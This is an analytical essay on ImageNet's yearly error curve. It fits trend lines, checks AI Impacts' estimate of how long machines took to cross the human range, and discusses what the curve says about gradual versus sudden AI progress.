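Yearly contests can also hide jumps. If the best error stayed at 10 percent for eleven months and then fell to 6.4 percent overnight, the contest results would look the same as if it had fallen a little every week. Published papers sometimes show which happened.

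Microsoft's February 2015 result of 4.94 percent splits the 46 percent drop between the 2014 and 2015 winning errors into two drops of similar size, the first over 175 days and the second over 280. The error fell at an annual rate of 46 percent before the February result and 35 percent between that result and ResNet.

### Other starting years and other entries

The fitted rate barely changes if we choose the data differently:

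| Data | Fitted drop (%) | Furthest below the line | Furthest above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning series, 2012 to 2017 | 34 per contest | 2015, by 21% | 2017, by 15% |
| The same, with actual dates | 36 per year | 2015, by 15% | 2013, by 16% |
| With dates and Microsoft's February 2015 result | 35 per year | February 2015, by 14% | 2013, by 19% |
| Winning series, 2010 to 2017 | 33 per contest | 2015, by 22% | 2013, by 16% |
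| Best entry with any data, 2012 to 2017 | 33 per contest | 2015, by 20% | 2017, by 13% |
| Odds instead of error, 2012 to 2017 | 36 per contest | 2015, by 23% | 2017, by 17% |

All six versions share most of their points, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent curves would be. The individual yearly drops are more sensitive to which entries are counted. If the best entry counts regardless of its training data, the 2012 drop is 41 percent instead of 36, and the 2013 drop is 27 percent instead of 28. A curve made only of entries that used outside data would be misleading, because their best error rose from 11.2 percent in 2013 to 11.4 percent in 2014, the year the field improved fastest. With single networks instead of ensembles, the drops are still large in 2014 and 2015 and smaller afterwards.

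Starting in 2010 adds the slowest step, from 28.2 to 25.8 percent. A single line through all eight contests averages that step with the faster ones after it, so it gives almost the same rate as before and hides the change of pace in 2012. Two lines describe the history better, one for hand-designed features and one for convolutional networks. The best errors from hand-designed features alone were 28.2, 25.8, 26.2 and 22.4 percent from 2010 to 2013, a drop of about 6 percent per contest. The error of the winning convolutional networks fell by 34 percent per contest.

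Seen this way, AlexNet's 36 percent drop in error was an ordinary step for a convolutional network. It stood out because earlier progress had been so slow, which is why AI Impacts could count it as 3 to 6 years of progress at the previous rate. Switching methods brought both an immediate gain and faster improvement afterward.

### Exponential or S-shaped?

If the error falls by the same proportion each year, the decline is exponential and appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. An S-shaped decline starts slowly, speeds up and then slows down. The two curves imply very different errors in later years, but six data points are too few to distinguish between them.

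One difficulty is where the data begin. If accuracy follows the sigmoid curve, the error is

$$e=\frac{1}{1+e^{k(t-t_0)}}$$

with $k$ setting the speed and $t_0$ the date at which the error is 50 percent. (The $e$ on the right is the mathematical constant 2.718.) Once the error is small, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters and the formula turns into an exponential decline. AlexNet's error was already only 16 percent, so the contest recorded little beyond this tail.

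The error could also follow an S-curve on a logarithmic scale. The relative drops suggest something like this, since they were small at first, large in the middle and smaller at the end. The table compares the fitted exponential from above with two other curves. The "1-point floor" curve assumes that wrong labels make 1 percentage point of error unavoidable and that the rest falls by 41 percent per contest. The S-curve starts near 30 percent and levels off at 2 percent, with its speed and midpoint fitted to all eight contests.

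| Year | Actual error (%) | Exponential (%) | With a 1-point floor (%) | S-curve (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 16.4 | 16.0 | 16.9 | 19.6 |
| 2013 | 11.7 | 10.5 | 10.4 | 12.5 |
| 2014 | 6.7 | 6.9 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| 2015 | 3.57 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| 2016 | 2.99 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 2017 | 2.25 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 2020 | – | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

From 2012 to 2017, the exponential is off by 9 percent on average and each of the other two curves by 7 percent. The other two have more adjustable parameters, which nearly always improves the fit, so their smaller error is no reason to prefer them. By 2020, however, their predictions differ by a factor of more than three.

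Later results favour the middle curve. Google's Noisy Student network had an error of 1.3 percent in 2020. That is too low for an S-curve that levels off at 2 percent, and about twice the 0.6 percent that the exponential predicts. The comparison is rough because the network used 300 million extra images and its score comes from the validation set. But the extra images should have lowered the error, so the exponential looks even less plausible. Epoch AI had a similar difficulty with much newer data. It fitted eight curve shapes to each of four measures of AI capability and found clear acceleration in three, but several shapes fitted each of these measures well, so it could not determine a growth rate.

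### Did reusing the test set exaggerate the fall?

ImageNet's contest used the same 100,000 test images for classification from 2012 to 2017, according to its data page. If teams gradually learned which designs happened to suit those images, part of the drop in the winning error would not have carried over to new photographs.

The rules limited how far teams could tune their systems to the test set. Contestants never saw the test labels, and in 2014 ImageNet allowed each team at most five entries, which had to be different algorithms rather than one algorithm with different settings. Luck can't have contributed much to the yearly falls in the winning error either. The 2016 contest had 172 entries across all its tasks. Even if every one had been an equally good classifier, picking the luckiest would have lowered the winning error by only about 0.15 percentage points, and by less if the systems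 made similar mistakes. The smallest yearly fall was 0.58 points, and the earlier winners had benefited from the same kind of luck, so luck would explain even less of the change between years.

Tuning on the public validation images was a bigger risk, since researchers could use them without limit. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* tested for this with 10,000 new photographs. Later networks lost less accuracy on the new images than earlier ones did, whereas they should have lost more if tuning had produced the progress. Each point of top-1 accuracy gained on the old images came with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new ones. AlexNet went from 56.5 to 44.0 percent, and the 152-layer ResNet from 78.3 to 67.0 percent, so ResNet's lead grew from 21.8 to 23.0 points. In relative terms, though, error fell less on the new images. From AlexNet to ResNet, top-1 error fell by 41 percent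 on the new images, from 56.0 to 33.0 percent, but halved on the old ones, from 43.5 to 21.7 percent. The paper attributes the lower scores mainly to slightly harder images, which would also explain the smaller relative fall in error. The test can't rule out overfitting that affected every network about equally, but that would leave the order of the networks and most of the descent unchanged.

A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the leading models. Akhtar and Reuel (2026) found that benchmarks with private test data were no better protected against saturation than those with public data. They also found that benchmarks curated by experts lasted longer than crowdsourced ones, and ImageNet's labels came from crowd workers.

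### The curve in debates on gradual and sudden progress

Writers on the future of AI have long disagreed about whether very capable systems will arrive through many small improvements or in a sudden leap. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the dispute to a 2008 debate between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, in which each invention built on the last. People who expect gradual progress often cite smooth curves from the past, and ImageNet's error curve is a natural example.

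Ryan Greenblatt used ImageNet in *researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, to argue that smooth curves may be a poor guide to future progress. He agreed that the best ImageNet results look smooth over time and attributed part of this to growing computing power. But he also thought that researchers tend to stop improving a system once it beats the current record, so a large advance shows up as a small step. His example is batch normalisation, a major advance that lowered the best published error only from 4.94 to 4.82 percent. Progress might be less smooth in the run-up to much more powerful AI if the incentives were different.

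The example is weaker than it looks because Microsoft and Google published those two results in the same month, so the small gap shows how close the labs were. Google's own best error had fallen by 28 percent in six months. The mechanism also applies less to the contest than to ordinary papers, because contestants didn't know their rivals' scores before the deadline and couldn't stop once they were ahead. Greenblatt himself names ResNet as a likely exception.

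One reader replied that such incentives add data points to a curve without preventing jumps. Another suggested that the first few key inventions in a technology bring larger jumps than later refinements, so the question is whether AI is already mature. ImageNet fits this pattern in absolute terms, since AlexNet's drop of 9.4 percentage points was the largest, but not in relative terms, because the error fell by a larger share in both 2014 and 2015.

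This dependence on the scale is a general problem. In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Lizka (2026) argues that people shouldn't infer speed-ups or slowdowns from scores without natural units. On a test that mixes many tasks, a ten-point gain early on may represent much more or less progress than a ten-point gain later. Lizka doesn't discuss ImageNet, but the objection applies to it. The organisers chose how many dog breeds to include, and the error depends heavily on which photographs they accept. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, three ways of choosing new, correctly labelled images from the same pool gave average top-5 accuracies that differed by 10 points. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten complains more bluntly that the gradual side can always find some measure or period in which a straight line more or less fits. Fitting the logarithm of the winning error from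 2012 onwards is open to this criticism, since it leaves out the slow years before AlexNet.

The results after 2012 still give some support to the view that the descent was gradual. From 2013 to 2017, the runner-up's error was never more than about 10 percent above the winner's. At the fitted rate of 36 percent a year, that lead amounts to less than three months of progress. Many capable teams were building on the same published methods, so removing any one winner would hardly have changed the curve.

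AlexNet is the exception, and the best evidence here for sudden progress. Even at the faster rate of improvement that followed, closing its lead over the runner-up would have taken about 13 months, and nothing in the earlier results suggested such a jump. If the 9 percent drop from 2010 to 2011 had repeated each year, the error in 2015 would have been about 18 percent, five times the actual figure. The same comment on Astral Codex Ten points out that steady private work can look like an instant leap to outsiders. This partly fits AlexNet, since the Toronto group had been improving its network for months before the contest, but the change was sudden for other teams because they saw only the final result.

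Neither episode is much evidence of how often jumps occur, because this is one curve with one clear break. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* relies instead on a broad survey of technologies. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with broad, human-like abilities.) It finds that large discontinuities in an ongoing curve are rare, and it treats the moment when a technology first works as a separate matter. The ImageNet series is evidence only about ongoing progress, since the first winner in 2010 already got 72 percent of the images right.

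## How many years did the crossing of the human range take?

The human range is the span of top-5 error between a chosen weak human score and a chosen strong one, and machines cross it in the time between beating the first and beating the second. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) puts the crossing at three years, from 2012 to 2015. Other reasonable choices of the two human scores give crossings of about one year to almost five, and stricter scoring moves the end to 2020 or later.

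### How well people do on the contest images

Very few people have taken the test. The untrained scores come from five people, all AI Impacts staff or their friends. They classified validation images, with no time limit, on a web page that Andrej Karpathy had written for the organisers' study of human accuracy. Their error rates ranged from 11 to 26 percent, with a median of 19 percent.

The organisers' study relied on two people who had practised the task. For each photograph, they picked up to five categories from the full list of 1,000, with 13 example pictures for each category, and took about a minute on average. The organisers also counted how often at least one of the two was right, as a rough guide to what a better human might achieve.

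| Who | Practice images | Images labelled | Wrong | Top-5 error (%) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest untrained tester | None | Not given | – | 26 | – |
| Median untrained tester | None | Not given | – | 19 | – |
| Best untrained tester | None | Not given | – | 11 | – |
| Second annotator | 100 | 258 | 31 | 12.0 | 8.6 to 16.6 |
| First annotator | 500 | 1,500 | 76 | 5.1 | 4.1 to 6.3 |
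| Either annotator right | – | 204 | 5 | 2.4 | 1.1 to 5.6 |

The ordinary formula for the uncertainty of a proportion works badly with only five errors, so these intervals come from Wilson's formula:

$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of images the person got wrong, $n$ is the number of images, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval.

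AI Impacts doesn't give the number of images per tester, so the formula can't be applied to the untrained scores. But five scores are enough for a rough bound on the median. A randomly chosen person is equally likely to score above or below the median, so the chance that all five land on the same side is $2\times(1/2)^5$, or about 6 percent. We can be about 94 percent confident that the median untrained error lies between the lowest and highest scores, 11 and 26 percent. That confidence is somewhat too high, because the testers were AI Impacts' staff and friends rather than a random sample.

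The 2.4 percent figure is a low estimate of human error, because a photograph counted as correct if either of two annotators was right. With five guesses each, they had up to ten guesses per photograph. On the other hand, the organisers thought that two of the five photographs both annotators got wrong were mislabelled.

Much of the gap between untrained and practised people comes from knowing the list of categories. According to the organisers, untrained annotators most often go wrong by overlooking a category they don't know exists. Someone looking at a desk might choose "laptop" and "screen" and never think of "space bar", which is also a category. This mistake accounted for about half of the second annotator's errors and 18 of the first annotator's 76. Without it, the second annotator's error rate would have been roughly 6 percent instead of 12, and the first's roughly 4 percent instead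 of 5. Karpathy (2014), in *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet*, reports that people still had error rates of up to 13 to 15 percent when he cut the list to about 100 categories.

### Checking the three-year estimate

AI Impacts counts the years from when AlexNet beat the median untrained tester to when ResNet beat the first annotator. The two machine scores it uses are different kinds of error. AlexNet's 15.3 percent is the test error of an entry trained on outside data, while ResNet's 4.49 percent is the validation error of a single network. The corresponding errors in the winning series are 16.4 and 3.57 percent.

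With either set of scores, the crossing runs from the 2012 contest to the 2015 contest. Both of AlexNet's scores are below 19 percent, the top of the human range, while the 2011 winner's 25.8 percent is well above it. Both of ResNet's scores are below 5.1 percent, the bottom of the range, while GoogLeNet's 6.66 percent is above it.

The answer depends on which dates are used. AI Impacts subtracts calendar years, and the two contest deadlines were 3.1 years apart. But Microsoft published a test error of 4.94 percent in February 2015, and ending the crossing there shortens it to 2.4 years. That result beat the human figure nine months before ResNet, which *Introduction to Computer Vision* calls the first system to do so.

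The start is also slightly uncertain, because machines could have passed 19 percent at any time between the 2011 and 2012 deadlines. The Toronto group's July 2012 network probably hadn't passed the median tester yet. Its top-1 error was between those of the best older method and AlexNet, which suggests a top-5 error of about 22 percent on the 2010 images.

The crossing began between July and September 2012 and must have ended between GoogLeNet's deadline in August 2014 and Microsoft's paper in February 2015. It therefore took between 1.9 and 2.6 years, so for the human scores that AI Impacts chose, two to two and a half years is a better answer than three.

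### Other human scores, other answers

The table below gives the crossing time in years for five pairs of human scores. The fourth column gives the time from one contest deadline to another, and the fifth gives the time from a contest deadline to Microsoft's February 2015 result. The last column shows how long the crossing would have taken if the error had fallen steadily at the fitted rate of 36 percent a year.

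| Range of top-5 error (%) | Machines enter | Machines leave | Years by contest | Years to February 2015 | Years at a steady rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 to 5.1 (weakest untrained to first annotator) | October 2011 | November 2015 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| 19 to 5.1 (median untrained to first annotator) | September 2012 | November 2015 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 12.0 to 5.1 (second annotator to first) | November 2013 | November 2015 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
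| 11 to 5.1 (best untrained to first annotator) | August 2014 | November 2015 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 19 to 2.4 (median untrained to either annotator right) | September 2012 | June 2017 | 4.7 | – | 4.6 |

The last column comes from

$$\text{years}=\frac{\ln(h_{\text{weak}}/h_{\text{strong}})}{-\ln(1-0.36)}$$

where $h_{\text{weak}}$ and $h_{\text{strong}}$ are the two human errors. Only their ratio matters. Halving the strong human's error adds about a year and a half to the crossing, whatever the starting point.

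Some of the starting dates are uncertain. The 2011 winner beat the weakest untrained tester by only 0.2 points, and Clarifai beat the second annotator by only 0.3. The second annotator's interval runs from 8.6 to 16.6 percent. If the true figure was near the top of that interval, AlexNet had already beaten it in 2012, but if it was near the bottom, no contest entry beat it until GoogLeNet in 2014. By contest dates, the crossing from the second annotator to the first could therefore have taken between 1.2 and 3.1 years. Counting the February 2015 result shortens the central estimate to about 15 months and the range to between half a year and 2.4 years.

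The best untrained tester also did slightly better than the second annotator, who had practised on 100 images. With samples this small, the difference could easily be chance, but it means "untrained" and "practised" aren't clearly separate levels.

### How uncertain is the exit date?

Microsoft's February 2015 paper describes its result as the first to surpass human-level performance. Its error of 4.94 percent was 0.13 percentage points below the first annotator's unrounded 5.07 percent. On 1,500 images, that difference is about two mistakes, while the annotator's 95 percent confidence interval extends about 17 mistakes to either side.

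If the annotator's true error was 6.3 percent, the top of the interval, machines may have passed it in January 2015, provided Baidu's result of 5.98 percent can be trusted. If it was 4.1 percent, the bottom of the interval, machines passed it only in the November contest. The date when machines passed the annotator is therefore uncertain by about ten months. This uncertainty doesn't matter if only contest results are counted, because the 2014 winner's error was above the whole interval and the 2015 winner's was below it.

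GoogLeNet's 6.66 percent was only just above the interval, but a direct comparison on the same 1,500 images is stronger evidence that machines were still in the human range in 2014. The annotator alone was right on 72 images, and GoogLeNet alone on 46. If the two had been equally good, the difference between these counts would have had a standard deviation of $\sqrt{72+46}$, or about 11 images. The annotator's lead of 26 was 2.4 times that.

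All of this accounts only for chance in which photographs were selected. It can't show how well other people would do with the same practice, and the better end of the human range is based on a single person.

The end of the longest range in the table is even less certain. The interval for "either annotator right" runs from 1.1 to 5.6 percent, so machines could have passed the true figure as early as February 2015, or might still not have passed it by 2020, when Google's Noisy Student network had a validation error of 1.3 percent.

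### The path through the range

The largest drop in error took machines into the human range but not past it. The 2011 winner had about the same error as the weakest untrained tester. A year later, AlexNet's error of 16.4 percent was lower than that of at least three of the five testers. The 2012 runner-up's error of 26.2 percent was slightly higher than all of theirs, and the best hand-designed system of 2013 still had a higher error than the median tester. Without convolutional networks, machines would have been near the high-error edge of the human range for at least another year.

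The winning systems moved through the human range in several steps. On a logarithmic scale from 19 to 5.1 percent error, AlexNet was 11 percent of the way through, Clarifai 37 percent and GoogLeNet 80 percent. The winning systems of 2013 and 2014 were better than most untrained people and worse than the best practised person. In 2014 the organisers predicted that people would soon outperform the best systems only with considerable effort, expertise and time.

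Machines took far longer to cross the human range in board games. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) counts about 49 years, from a beginner-level program in 1957 to one rated above the best human in 2006. Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) gives more than 30 years, from before 1987 to 2017. For draughts, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) estimates about 38 years, ending in 1994. But the ranges aren't equally wide, because the strong human in the games is a world champion with decades of practice, while the one on ImageNet had practised on 500 photographs.

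### One guess and better-trained people

In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) tested better-trained people and used a stricter score. Five of the researchers trained for about two months on validation images, with special exercises for difficult groups such as terriers and monkeys. They wrote a guide to 431 of the categories, and a dog show judge helped with the most difficult breeds. Each then labelled 2,000 photographs, half from the original validation set and half from the new test set built by the same procedure. They could look at 100 example pictures per category instead of 13.

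Shankar and colleagues scored people and networks by multi-label accuracy, which allows one guess per picture and counts it as right if it matches anything in the picture. They preferred this to top-5 error because a program that recognises a turtle can simply list all five of ImageNet's turtle categories.

| | All categories, original images (%) | All categories, new images (%) | Objects only, original images (%) | Objects only, new images (%) |
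|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller with the lowest overall score | 91.9 | 91.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Labeller with the highest overall score on the original images | 97.3 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 |
| Best network | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 |

All five labellers were 3 to 9 percentage points better than networks from early 2015, when Microsoft announced that it had passed the human level, so on this measure machines had not yet entered the range of trained people. Shankar and colleagues describe the best networks of 2020 as on a par with their best labeller, though in their own paired test the labeller was still ahead by more than chance would easily explain ($p=0.037$). On the new photographs, every labeller scored higher than the best network, although the weakest labeller's lead was small enough to be due to chance.

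Three of the five labellers had seen the test images before, because they had helped decide which labels were correct. They waited more than six months before starting their training, and the earlier exposure doesn't seem to have mattered much, since the labeller with the highest score on the original images was one of the two who had never seen them. The correct labels also depended partly on the labellers' own judgement, but when Vasudevan and colleagues revised the labels in 2022, the best labeller's score rose only from 97.3 to 97.4 percent.

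By then, two networks had a higher overall score than that labeller. If the strong human is a well-trained person with one guess, the crossing ends sometime between 2020 and 2022 instead of in 2015. Counting from AlexNet's 2012 result, it would take eight to ten years instead of three. That figure mixes two measures, because nobody has tested untrained people with one guess in the same way, but it shows how much the three-year estimate depends on allowing five guesses and on a human who had practised fairly little.

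### Passing the average while failing easy images

An average can also hide large differences between kinds of image. GoogLeNet and the first annotator had fairly similar errors in 2014, but only 30 of the 148 images that at least one of them got wrong defeated both. The organisers sorted the mistakes by cause:

| Cause | GoogLeNet's 102 errors | The annotator's 76 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Several objects in the picture | 24 | 12 |
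| Small or thin object | 22 | 0 |
| Photo filter | 13 | 0 |
| Drawing, toy, statue or other abstract version | 6 | 0 |
| Similar species or breeds | 7 | 28 |
| Annotator didn't think of the category | – | 18 |

Excluding mistakes about similar species and breeds, the annotator got 3.2 percent of the images wrong and GoogLeNet got 6.3 percent wrong. The human level would have been harder to reach in a contest with fewer dogs.

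Later tests show the same pattern. In the test by Shankar and colleagues, all five people mislabelled ten of the original and new photographs, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 networks mislabelled 27, mostly of everyday objects, including a cup and a nail. In 2022, when networks had overtaken the best human labeller overall, Vasudevan and colleagues found that this person was still slightly better on objects. Networks must therefore have passed that person earlier on animals than on objects, and a single crossing date averages over the two categories.

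Current models still show this kind of unevenness, even on questions unrelated to dog breeds. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 short questions in groups of four close variants. One question asks how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The team kept a group only if at least three of four people had solved its original question. People answered these original questions correctly 90.8 percent of the time, while the five best models averaged 96 to 98 percent on a single try across all the questions.

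The team then required a model to answer all four variants correctly four times each, for 16 right answers in a row. The five best models managed this for only 85.8 percent of the groups on average. Across all 18 models, 73 percent of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, most often by misjudging a position or direction or by miscounting. The visual questions were harder for the models than the mathematics and reasoning questions, although people had found them easier.

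OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8 percent of the time on a single try. If its mistakes had been random, it would have passed about 70 percent of the groups, since $0.978^{16}\approx 0.70$. It passed 92.4 percent, so its mistakes were concentrated on a small number of questions. Different models also tended to fail on the same questions. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant and made few mistakes on the other three.

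This is good evidence that a system can beat the human average and still fail on things most people find easy. It is weaker evidence of how common such failures are, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that some model had already got wrong. They also didn't ask people to answer all the variants several times. A person who was right 90.8 percent of the time and made mistakes at random would get 16 in a row right only about 21 percent of the time. Real people would probably do better, because their mistakes also cluster on particular questions, but nobody has measured by how much.
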